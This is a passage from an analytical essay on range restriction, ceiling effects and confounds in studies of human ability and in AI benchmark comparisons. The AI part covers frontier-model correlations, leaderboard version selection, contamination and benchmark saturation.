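where a negative *c* means that the curve flattens. They repeated this test on people more than 1 SD above the mean, and compared the slopes in four bands of ability. In all four datasets performance rose with ability throughout the range, and the slope was commonly steeper at the top than at the bottom.

The lack of a plateau is convincing because two features of the college data should have flattened the curve. Grades have a maximum, and the researchers measured SAT takers' grades relative to others at the same college, so the highest scorers often competed against able classmates. The steeper slope at the top is less certain. Students who got into college with low scores probably had other strengths, which would make the bottom of the curve too shallow. The top band also started at only 1 SD above the mean, and in a normal distribution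 only one in seven people above that point is also above 2 SDs.

Evidence from more selective colleges supports the same conclusion. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) examined students at several of the most selective American universities. Scoring one SD higher on the SAT or ACT entrance exams predicted a gain in first-year grades four times as large as having high school grades one SD higher did. High school grades may have predicted less partly because so many of these students had nearly perfect grades.

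Samples of the general population avoid the selection caused by college admissions. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* uses data on the jobs, education, health and social lives of 48,558 people in four American and British cohorts. Most outcomes either rose roughly in a straight line with ability or had almost no relation to it. Allowing the line to curve explained an average of only 0.1% more of the variance, and there was no evidence of a threshold beyond which more ability stopped helping.

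That 0.1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because so few people score above 120. Even if each SD of ability raised an outcome by 0.3 SD up to an IQ of 120 and had no effect beyond it, allowing for the bend would explain only another 0.2% of the variance. Stronger evidence is that nearly all the bends were tiny or did not reappear in other cohorts or later surveys. But a representative sample of this size would include only about 65 people with IQs above 145, so it cannot show much about extreme ability.

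### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high school students, with up to six contestants per country. They attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) follows all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, using records of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations up to 2015. The sample was selected for ability as teenagers and includes people who never became mathematicians, so selection on later success could not flatten the curve relating ability to achievement.

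The average score was 16 (SD 11). The table shows the gain associated with each extra point, adjusted for country and year.

| Outcome | Average for all contestants | Gain per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1.0 percentage point |
| Mathematics publications | 3.3 | 2.6% |
| Citations | 35 | 4.3% |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 0.9% | 0.12 percentage points |
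| Fields Medal | Under 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points |

Agarwal and Gaule plotted the average outcome at each score and found that doctorates, publications and citations rose clearly with score. The patterns for congress speakers and Fields medallists were similar but noisier. Agarwal and Gaule did not report a formal test for a bend at the top of the range. However, a separate analysis of contestants who scored close to a medal cutoff allowed the slope to change at the cutoff and found no significant change.

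Much of the rise in publications probably reflects career choice, since high scorers are more likely to take doctorates in mathematics. If only people with these doctorates published, and the high scorers among them published no more than the others, this difference alone would produce about three quarters of the gain in publications and citations. The same calculation gives only about a third of the gain in congress invitations, so ability seems to matter for exceptional achievement even among people who become mathematicians.

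Comparisons with other mathematicians suggest the same. Olympiad gold medallists with doctorates were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as doctoral graduates of the ten leading mathematics departments. That ratio is very uncertain because the study included only 145 such gold medallists and fewer than ten Fields medallists.

Points on harder problems also seemed to predict doctorates more strongly. In Agarwal and Gaule's appendix, an extra point on the two hardest problems was associated with an increase of 1.3 percentage points in the chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for a point on the other four. We would expect this if many of the best contestants solved all the easier problems, because their scores on those problems would then be identical. However, the difference is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

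Opportunity also mattered. Contestants from low-income countries were 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. A 14-point difference in contest score was associated with an equally large gap. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that poorer countries have worse universities and people there may need to choose careers that pay sooner. Contestants from these countries may also have trained harder for the Olympiad, in which case the same score would indicate less ability.

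### Finnish inventors

Patents provide a similar test in a much broader population. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, matched European patent records to 1.45 million Finns, of whom 9,844 had become inventors by 2013. About 1.2% of the men had at least one patent. The data also include many of the scores of men born from 1961 onwards on the army's visuospatial test, which asks conscripts to complete a pattern with a missing piece.

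Terviö notes in a summary of the results that the share of inventors rises with the score all the way to the top. About 7% of men with the highest score are inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. This is good evidence against a plateau, although the test cannot distinguish among men who got the highest score.

As with SMPY's patents, linear returns to ability could produce this steep rise. Suppose the top scorers average 2.3 SDs above the mean, inventive output rises by 0.4 SD for each SD of ability, and the 1.2% of men with the greatest output hold patents. About 7% of the top scorers would then be inventors, compared with about 0.3% of men below the median. The correlation between a man's score and whether he holds a patent would still be only about 0.11, because most able men never invent anything. Agarwal and Gaule call an earlier Finnish estimate of this correlation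 "relatively weak", which is compatible with the large difference between high and low scorers.

Family background may account for part of the difference. In the study, 19% of male inventors had a parent with a master's degree, compared with 6% of all Finns in the sample. To test whether parents' education caused some of the difference, Aghion and colleagues used the distance between a parent's birthplace and the nearest university when the parent was 19. New universities shortened this distance for some parents, for reasons that probably had little to do with their future children's ability. The results imply that having a parent with a master's degree raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.7% across the sample.

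Estimates for the men with test scores were similar. If having educated parents raises both a man's score and his chance of inventing, the returns curve is steeper than ability alone would make it. Aghion and colleagues chose the visuospatial score partly because schooling seems to affect it less than verbal or arithmetic scores.

### The creativity threshold

The best-known evidence for a real plateau comes from research on creativity. The psychologist J. P. Guilford suggested in 1967 that intelligence and creativity correlate more strongly among less intelligent people. Researchers usually tested this by splitting a sample at an IQ of 120 and comparing the correlations on either side, but range restriction makes that test misleading. Even if the true relation is a straight line with an overall correlation of 0.3, the correlation will be about 0.26 below 120 and 0.13 above it.

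Jauk and colleagues (2013) used a better method, segmented regression, on 297 people. It fits two straight lines that meet at whichever breakpoint best fits the data, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold in advance. It also compares slopes instead of correlations. The tests of creative potential asked people to think of ideas, such as unusual uses for an everyday object. The number of ideas stopped rising with intelligence at an IQ of about 85. The threshold was about 100 when they scored people on their two most original ideas, and about 120 when they required many original ideas.

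They found no threshold for creative achievement, which, according to *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, they measured by having people rate their own accomplishments in eight fields, including literature, music, cooking and science, on a scale from never having tried the activity to having sold their work. More intelligence may therefore stop helping people on a short test of ideas but still help them produce creative work, which is closer to what claims about success in life are about.

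The way the threshold moved suggests a ceiling effect. If most people of average intelligence can think of two original ideas, that measure leaves little room for more intelligent people to do better, and scores on a more demanding measure will stop rising at a higher level of intelligence. The thresholds could also be real, since producing many original ideas may require more intelligence than producing two.

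The sample was also small for locating a bend at an IQ of 120. A representative group of 297 people includes only about 27 above 120. Among them, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would extend about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, while the slope below 120 might be only 0.3. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a slope of 0.3 from zero, researchers would need about 480 people above 120, which would require a sample of about 5,300 from the general population.

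*Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* suggests that ill or careless participants can also create false thresholds, and notes that a few participants in this kind of research had measured IQs of about 60. Suppose that intelligence and creativity are unrelated, but that 5% of participants are ill or careless and score 2 SDs lower than they should on both tests. People who score 70 on the IQ test will then average 0.56 SD below normal on creativity, because many of them were ill or careless. Those who score 85 will average only 0.10 SD below normal, and those who score 100 or more will be almost exactly normal. This looks like a threshold near 85, even though intelligence has no effect at any level. Such participants could explain the lowest of the three thresholds, but they explain one at 120 poorly.

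Attempts to confirm the threshold have had mixed results. A later test used three methods, including segmented regression, and found no threshold in either of two other samples. Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, analysed eight studies with 12,255 people and called the evidence for the threshold mixed. They found consistent support for a different claim, that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity.

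If intelligence is a necessary condition for creativity, some combinations of scores, such as high creativity with low intelligence, never occur. This does not imply a plateau. Even a straight-line relation makes such combinations extremely rare. With a correlation of 0.3, a sample of 1,000 people would probably contain nobody more than 2 SDs below average in intelligence and more than 2 SDs above average in creativity.

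*A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* proposes that the effect of intelligence depends on other characteristics, such as openness to new experiences. If so, the returns to intelligence might be nearly flat in one group and steep in another, and the overall average would describe neither well.

### Why pay can misstate the returns to ability

Pay can rise steeply with talent without large differences in what people contribute. *The Economics of Superstars* (Rosen, 1981) explains how small differences in talent can lead to very large differences in pay when customers strongly prefer the best performer and one performer can serve many customers at little extra cost, as a singer can by selling recordings.

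In an extreme case, suppose each of a million listeners wants one recording and copying costs nothing. The best singer's recording is worth €10 to each listener and the second-best singer's is worth €9.90. If they compete on price, the best singer can win every customer by charging almost 10 cents more than the second-best, even when the second-best singer's price is close to zero. The best singer then earns about €100,000 and the other earns nothing, although their recordings differ in value by only 1%.

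Pay in such a market depends on being better than the next person. If both recordings became 1% better, each listener would gain about 10 cents' worth of music, but the singers' earnings would hardly change. A steep earnings curve therefore doesn't measure the gain from making everyone more able. Earnings can also understate the value of ability. Agarwal and Gaule point out that mathematical discoveries have helped with cryptography, telecommunications and weather simulation, and mathematicians receive little of the value of these uses.

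Institutions can also enlarge small differences in ability. For example, someone who narrowly wins a place on a doctoral programme may get better supervisors and job offers than someone who narrowly misses out. The returns curve then overstates what the extra ability would achieve by itself.

Olympiad medal cutoffs provide a partial test of whether the medals themselves improve careers. In 2000, for instance, contestants needed 30 points for a gold medal, and those with 29 received silver. If medals mattered, people just above a cutoff should do much better than those just below it. Agarwal and Gaule estimated that a better medal raised the chance of a mathematics doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 6.3, and found no clear effect on publications or citations. Medals therefore do not seem to explain why achievement rises with score, but the estimates are imprecise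 and do not cover other advantages, such as admission to a leading university.

### How to recognise a real plateau

Researchers who find a plateau should first establish that the curve is flat at the top. This requires a confidence interval for the slope there that is narrow enough to exclude the slope lower down. Researchers can then change the parts of the study that might have caused the plateau.

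| Change to the study | If the plateau is real | If the study's design caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the ablest people a harder test | Those with higher scores do no better | Those with higher scores do better |
| Use an outcome measure with a higher maximum | The curve flattens at the same level of ability | It flattens later or keeps rising |
| Include people who failed or dropped out | The curve stays flat | The curve rises |
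| Group people by ability instead of success | Average outcomes stay level | Average outcomes rise |
| Repeat the study in a new sample | The plateau starts at about the same level | It moves or disappears |

Each change checks for a particular artifact, so a plateau that remains with a harder ability test could still come from a cap on the outcome measure. That measure should also match the claim, since earnings can plateau in rank without plateauing in euros.

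If a limit outside the person causes a real plateau, changing that limit should move the plateau. For instance, if a factory's output limits how much its best salespeople can sell, a bigger factory should let them outsell the others.

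## Correlations among AI models of similar capability

People who compare AI models usually look at the leading few, and they often find that the model with the best benchmark scores is not the one that users prefer. The leading models are unusually similar in capability, so range restriction would weaken the correlation between capability and usefulness among them even if returns never diminished. Some people nevertheless conclude from these comparisons that extra capability no longer makes models more useful.

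### An example with eight frontier models

Suppose that a benchmark correlates at 0.9 with usefulness across all AI models, and that scores among frontier models have an SD one fifth as large. The range restriction formula, with ρ at 0.9 and *u* at 0.2, gives

*r* = 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ √(0.19 + 0.81 × 0.04) ≈ 0.38

The benchmark explains 81% of the variance in usefulness across all models but only 15% among frontier models. The slope is 0.9 in both groups.

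Samples of frontier models are also tiny, because few developers can build such models. The table shows how the correlation and its uncertainty change as the models in a sample of eight become more similar in capability.

| SD of scores, compared with all models | Correlation | 95% interval with eight models |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.03 to 0.94 |
| One fifth | 0.38 | −0.44 to 0.86 |
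| One tenth | 0.20 | −0.59 to 0.79 |

If the true correlation is 0.38, about 18% of samples of eight models would show a negative correlation by chance, and only about one in seven would show a significant positive one. An 80% chance of detecting the correlation would require about 52 models. The slope is no easier to estimate. An estimate of 0.9 from eight models would have an interval from about −1.1 to 2.9, which includes zero and a slope three times as steep as the true one.

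Random error in benchmark scores weakens the correlation further. If error accounts for 1% of the variance in scores across all models, it accounts for 25% among models whose scores have one fifth the standard deviation. Selecting the most useful models instead of the highest scorers would also flatten the slope of usefulness on benchmark score, as it does in samples of successful people. If the standard deviation of usefulness then fell to one fifth of its original value, the slope would fall from 0.9 to 0.16.

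### How agreement between benchmarks depends on the models

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree*, compared dozens of benchmarks using results for more than 200 models up to January 2024. They calculated how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed on the order of models, both for groups picked at random and for groups of models next to each other in the ranking. Agreement was lower among neighbouring models, and the gap widened as the groups became smaller. Benchmarks that agreed well across a wide range of models almost never agreed on the top three.

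Perlitz and colleagues also found that with only a few models, the correlation between two benchmarks varied from sample to sample, with an SD of nearly 0.25. They compared another benchmark with Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The correlation ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included. They recommended using at least ten models, picked at random from the full range, and reporting agreement separately for wide and narrow groups. If a benchmark cannot reliably separate its own top three models, they noted, its ranking of those models cannot agree with rankings from other benchmarks.

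The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation between benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied a public leaderboard of 4,576 open models, which anyone can download. Across all the models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlated at about 0.5. Among 188 models with more detailed public results, the correlation was −0.64.

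Sha and Zhao attribute most of this reversal to the different mix of model sizes in the smaller group. But holding size constant within that group barely changed the correlation, so they suggest that selection or training styles also contributed. Well-known models were overrepresented among the 188. If models become well known by excelling at either kind of task, collider bias would create an apparent trade-off between the two. Selecting the 188 models with the highest combined scores would turn a correlation of 0.5 into about −0.44. The actual selection was much looser, so collider bias probably explains only part of the reversal.

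Range restriction lowers the correlation between two benchmarks less when they measure nearly the same thing. BBH and MMLU-Pro, two others on the leaderboard, correlated at 0.96 across all models and at 0.88 among the largest, which have at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### Samples that mix old and new models

A very wide sample can produce the opposite error. Later models benefit from more computing power, more data and better methods, so models released years apart differ on almost every task, and almost any two measures of them will correlate strongly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to show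 higher correlations. One benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only those released since December 2024.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from models' release dates. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks. If it explains 60% of the variance in each of two benchmarks, they will correlate at 0.6 even if they have nothing else in common. Among the 19 models with scores on all five, one underlying dimension captured 90% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the average fell to 0.71. Models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark therefore still tended to do so on the others.

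*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) reached a similar result with more recent models. It used leaderboard data from July 2026 covering 96 configurations (models at particular settings) on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks in which a model uses tools. Release date and scale alone predicted about 46% of the variance in scores on those four, while a configuration's average score on the other benchmarks predicted 77%. That average therefore accounts for at least 58% of the variance that date and scale leave unexplained, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.76. This is much higher than the 0.38 in the frontier example, but configurations of similar date and scale can still differ widely in capability.

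Model size has much the same effect as time. Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 open models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and argued that apparent general ability in such data is often a proxy for parameter count. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests in that study from 0.64 to 0.48.

Whether to use the raw or the adjusted correlation depends on the purpose. If larger and newer models score higher because they are more capable, adjusting for size and date also removes real differences in capability, which is a form of range restriction. Someone choosing between today's models needs to know how well a benchmark separates models of the same generation, while someone forecasting whether the next generation will be more useful needs data from several generations. But those data alone cannot show that capability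 made later models more useful, because capability also correlates with everything else that rose over the same years, including developers' revenue.

### Is there one general capability?

People's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and psychologists attribute much of this correlation to a single hidden quantity called the general factor. AI benchmarks show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Zhu's data, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. Removing the effect of release date lowered this to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points.

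The number of factors depends partly on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracts eight, including social and ethical judgement and specialised knowledge, and finds that model size has little effect on seven of them. Using a rule chosen in advance, Zhu found only one. Yet three factors predicted scores on the work benchmarks slightly better than a simple average, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. That advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so the evidence for abilities beyond the first is weak.

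Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, it captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, and the factor would capture around 60% on average even if their scores were random, so the 64% is almost no evidence either way. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

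A strong general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

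If the deep explanation is right, a model that improves on one benchmark will probably also become more useful for other tasks. If the contingent explanation is right, a developer could raise a benchmark score through specialised training without making the model much better at other tasks, even though the benchmark correlates strongly with usefulness across existing models. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker dimension of its data. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of this dimension, and did relatively well on tasks that involve operating software and relatively poorly on vision and advanced maths.

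### Benchmarks and user preferences

Correlations between benchmarks show only that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Ratings of models' answers are a closer measure of usefulness, although people may prefer a less accurate answer. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compares 106 models from Arena and finds that the average judged quality of a model's answers correlates at 0.66 with an index of benchmark scores.

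A correlation also depends on whether it compares models or single answers. In the same data, differences between models account for only 9% of the variance in the quality of individual answers. The benchmark index would therefore correlate at only about 0.2 with the quality of a single answer (0.66 times the square root of 0.09). A user who tries two models once each could easily prefer the weaker one, but the better model's advantage could still be valuable over thousands of questions.

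*RSI Arena* (2026) compares benchmarks with human ratings for ten models. The overall correlation was 0.73, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. It was 0.95 for WildBench, which uses an AI model to grade chat answers, but 0.10 for AIME 2026 and −0.30 for HMMT, two maths competitions. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The true correlation for AIME could be from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the maths results don't show that mathematical ability is useless to users.

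*RSI Arena* also offers a reason for the disagreement. Voters chose the longer of two answers 72% of the time, while a model can do well in a maths competition by reasoning at length and then giving a very short answer. The model with the best AIME score often gave people short or forced answers. In that case, a developer might make the model more useful by changing how it presents its answers, without affecting its maths ability.

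Correlations with human preferences may also shrink after a benchmark's release. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) tests 23 models and finds that every such benchmark it compares correlates less with Arena rankings than its creators reported. This may be because newer models are closer together in capability, or because developers trained for these benchmarks. Regression to the mean could also contribute if researchers try several designs on a small set of models and publish the one that agrees best with Arena.

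### Models from the same family

Studies of people can usually treat participants as independent, apart from siblings and classmates. AI models are often much more closely related, because developers release several sizes of one model and others adapt it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models that share one architecture and sorts them into six groups, each descended from a different original model.

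Related models provide less information about a correlation than the same number of independent models. For example, if 21 models come from six families of about equal size, and 80% of the variance in both benchmark scores and usefulness lies between families, they are equivalent to roughly eight independent models for estimating the correlation. If the observed correlation is 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is 0.23 to 0.82 when all 21 are treated as independent, but −0.18 to 0.92 with an effective sample size of eight.

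Pooling model families can also create a correlation that does not exist within any of them. If half of a sample consists of Claude models that are relatively good at operating software and weaker at maths, and the other half consists of another company's models with the opposite profile, the two abilities will seem to conflict, though this may only reflect what the two companies chose to work on.

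Counting different settings of one model as separate models causes similar problems. The leaderboard that Zhu used lists a model separately for each level of reasoning effort. When Zhu counted each underlying model once, the largest factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and removing the effect of release date lowered that share by 24 percentage points instead of 15.

### Which versions and scores developers publish

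Developers also influence which models enter a sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers could see the ratings of private versions and choose which to release, an option that people taking an IQ test don't usually have.

The highest of several ratings is partly due to luck. With evenly matched opponents, a rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest-rated of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes each, the excess would be about 13 points. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the AI developer Cohere, tested this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between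 them.

Arena replied, correctly, that a gap of this size is within the expected statistical noise. But noise is what allows a developer to gain by submitting more versions, and the disagreement is mainly about the size of that gain. Singh and colleagues describe a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which cannot both be right. Arena's simulation, with 50 versions and 3,000 votes, produced a gain of about 11 points, close to what the standard error implies.

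Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes between picking a version that scored well by luck and picking a better one. Only a better version will keep its lead as new votes arrive after release. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately, but the released model's score remains preliminary until it has enough new votes.

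Collecting new votes does not correct the score of a model version that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in models' training data from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment does not show how much a real Arena rating would rise. The result is still evidence that training can raise a score much more than general ability.

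A gain of 10 or 20 points hardly affects a correlation across models whose ratings span several hundred points, but it can change the ranking of frontier models. If some developers test many versions and others test one, part of the variation in ratings within this group reflects the number of versions tested.

Developers can also leave out unflattering benchmark results. Krakauer's data came partly from developers' reports, and 58% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. If developers tend to publish only good scores, a model's weaknesses will be missing from the data. One solution is for a single organisation to test every model in the same way, as the operator of Zhu's leaderboard does. Another is to make every submitted result public and permanent, as on the open-model leaderboard Kearns used.

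### How to report a comparison of frontier models

Suppose a benchmark's scores have an SD of 15 points across all models and 3 points among eight frontier models. Researchers measure usefulness as the percentage of real tasks each model completes, which has an SD of 20 percentage points across all models. Among the frontier models, they find a correlation of 0.38 between benchmark score and usefulness (*p* = 0.35). They would mislead readers if they reported that "the benchmark does not predict usefulness among leading models."

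A better report would give the slope and its 95% interval. In this example, each extra benchmark point is associated with 1.2 more percentage points of tasks completed, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.9, so the data are compatible with no returns and with very steep ones. The report should also give the SD of scores in the sample and across all models, so readers can judge how much range restriction to expect.

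Researchers should list the models by family and repeat the analysis using one model from each family or leaving out one family at a time. A result that depends on one developer's models may reflect that developer's priorities. Researchers should also explain how they chose the models and whether developers picked the versions or scores.

The right sample depends on the population the claim is about. Researchers making a claim about today's leading models could include every model that meets a fixed standard. To show that returns flatten as capability grows, they need models with a wide range of capability and must test whether the slope is lower at the top. Eight models are too few for that test, but researchers could combine eight frontier models from each of seven periods and compare each model with the average for its period. This would remove the time trend and provide 56 models, slightly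 more than the 52 needed in the example. The approach works only if the slope is the same in every period and the models are not too closely related.

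## AI benchmarks near their maximum score

Even a well-chosen sample of models reveals little about capability if the benchmark's questions are no longer difficult for them. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so models that improve at a steady rate gain fewer and fewer points. The same happens to very able people on an IQ test with a low maximum score, but AI models reach the limits of their tests much sooner. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most benchmarks saturate within years, or even months, of release.

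### How steady progress becomes a plateau

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, have no upper limit. A model that answers half the questions correctly has log-odds of 0. A model that answers 75% correctly is right three times as often as it is wrong, so its log-odds are the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Each further increase of 1.1 triples the odds again.

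| Log-odds | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in score | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 points | 6% |
| 2.2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 points | 35% |
| 3.3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 70% |
| 4.4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 points | 88% |

The steps are equal in log-odds, but the last one adds only a tenth as many points as the first. For a job that needs ten correct answers in a row, the last step still raises the success rate from 70% to 88%, if errors occur independently. Someone who looked only at the scores might miss this improvement and conclude that progress had almost stopped.

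Converting scores to log-odds removes the bend in the curve, but it cannot restore the precision lost near the maximum score. On a benchmark with 100 questions, the difference between 50% and 75% is almost four standard errors, while the difference between 96.4% and 98.8% is only about one. Measuring the second difference as reliably as the first would take about 1,200 questions.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it loses this precision and no longer reliably separates the leading models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a simpler test: the best model leads the median model by less than 5% of the possible range. A benchmark could also meet this test because nearly every model fails it, or because the sampled models really are alike, so researchers who use the test should check that the scores are close to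 the maximum.

### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

If a benchmark contains faulty questions, even a perfect model may score well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of each problem and edits the code, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

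OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that the description did not specify, such as the exact name of a function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems found to be flawed are about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

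If no model could pass those 82 problems, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The best models would then have gone from 90% to 97% of that maximum, a rise of 1.25 in log-odds. If the maximum were 100%, the same scores would imply a rise of only 0.35. Ignoring such a ceiling could therefore make progress look less than a third as fast as it was.

However, this ceiling was not absolute, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. It had probably learned about the original fixes in training. For example, one hidden test required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the project had added this parameter around that time. OpenAI also probed versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions.

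Such contamination raises scores without raising ability. If a model with a score of 80.9% passed 31 of the 82 flawed problems from memory, it solved about 89% of the sound problems, not 97%. Faulty tests flatten the trend and contamination can steepen it, but the audit doesn't show which effect was larger. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

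### Floors and sudden jumps

Scores also cannot fall below zero, which can hide early progress. In 2022, researchers described "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent from smaller models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure might create these jumps, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Suppose an arithmetic problem has a ten-digit answer and earns a mark only if every digit is right. As the table shows, when accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 75%, the share of correct answers rises from almost zero to only 6%. Over the next two steps, it rises to 70%.

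All-or-nothing scoring may not explain every sudden jump in benchmark scores, and some gains in ability may really be sudden. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at different stages of training, using the probability they gave to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong. This smoother measure also began to improve only after the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. Still, a sudden jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability.

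Pass marks that no current model reaches can hide progress in the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's graded ratings rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

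### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

One way to follow progress past the ceiling of a single benchmark is to combine easy benchmarks with hard ones. Exam designers do this with item response models, which use people's answers to estimate both how able each person is and how difficult each question is. Ho and colleagues apply a similar method to whole benchmarks. Their formula is

log-odds of the score = *α* × (*C* − *D*)

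where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and that both it and a harder one have a slope of 1. Three models' scores are then enough to link the two benchmarks:

1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
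2. A newer model scores 90% on the easy benchmark. That is 2.2 in log-odds, so its capability is 2.2.
3. The newer model scores 10% on the hard benchmark, or −2.2 in log-odds. The hard benchmark's difficulty must therefore be 2.2 above the model's capability, at 4.4.
4. The latest model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 4.4.

The method makes it possible to compare the old model with the latest one, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. On the easy benchmark, the latest model would score about 99%, only nine points more than the newer model.

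These estimates depend on the benchmarks' slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty, and the latest model's capability, at 3.3. Researchers can't estimate the slope from one model tested on both benchmarks, so they need several models. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

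Faults in individual benchmarks can still distort a joined scale. The formula assumes that scores can reach 100%, so if faulty questions keep the best models at 95%, those models' capabilities will seem to level off unless harder benchmarks show otherwise. Very hard benchmarks can also distort the scale. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models had yet done well on them.

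### What one unit of capability means

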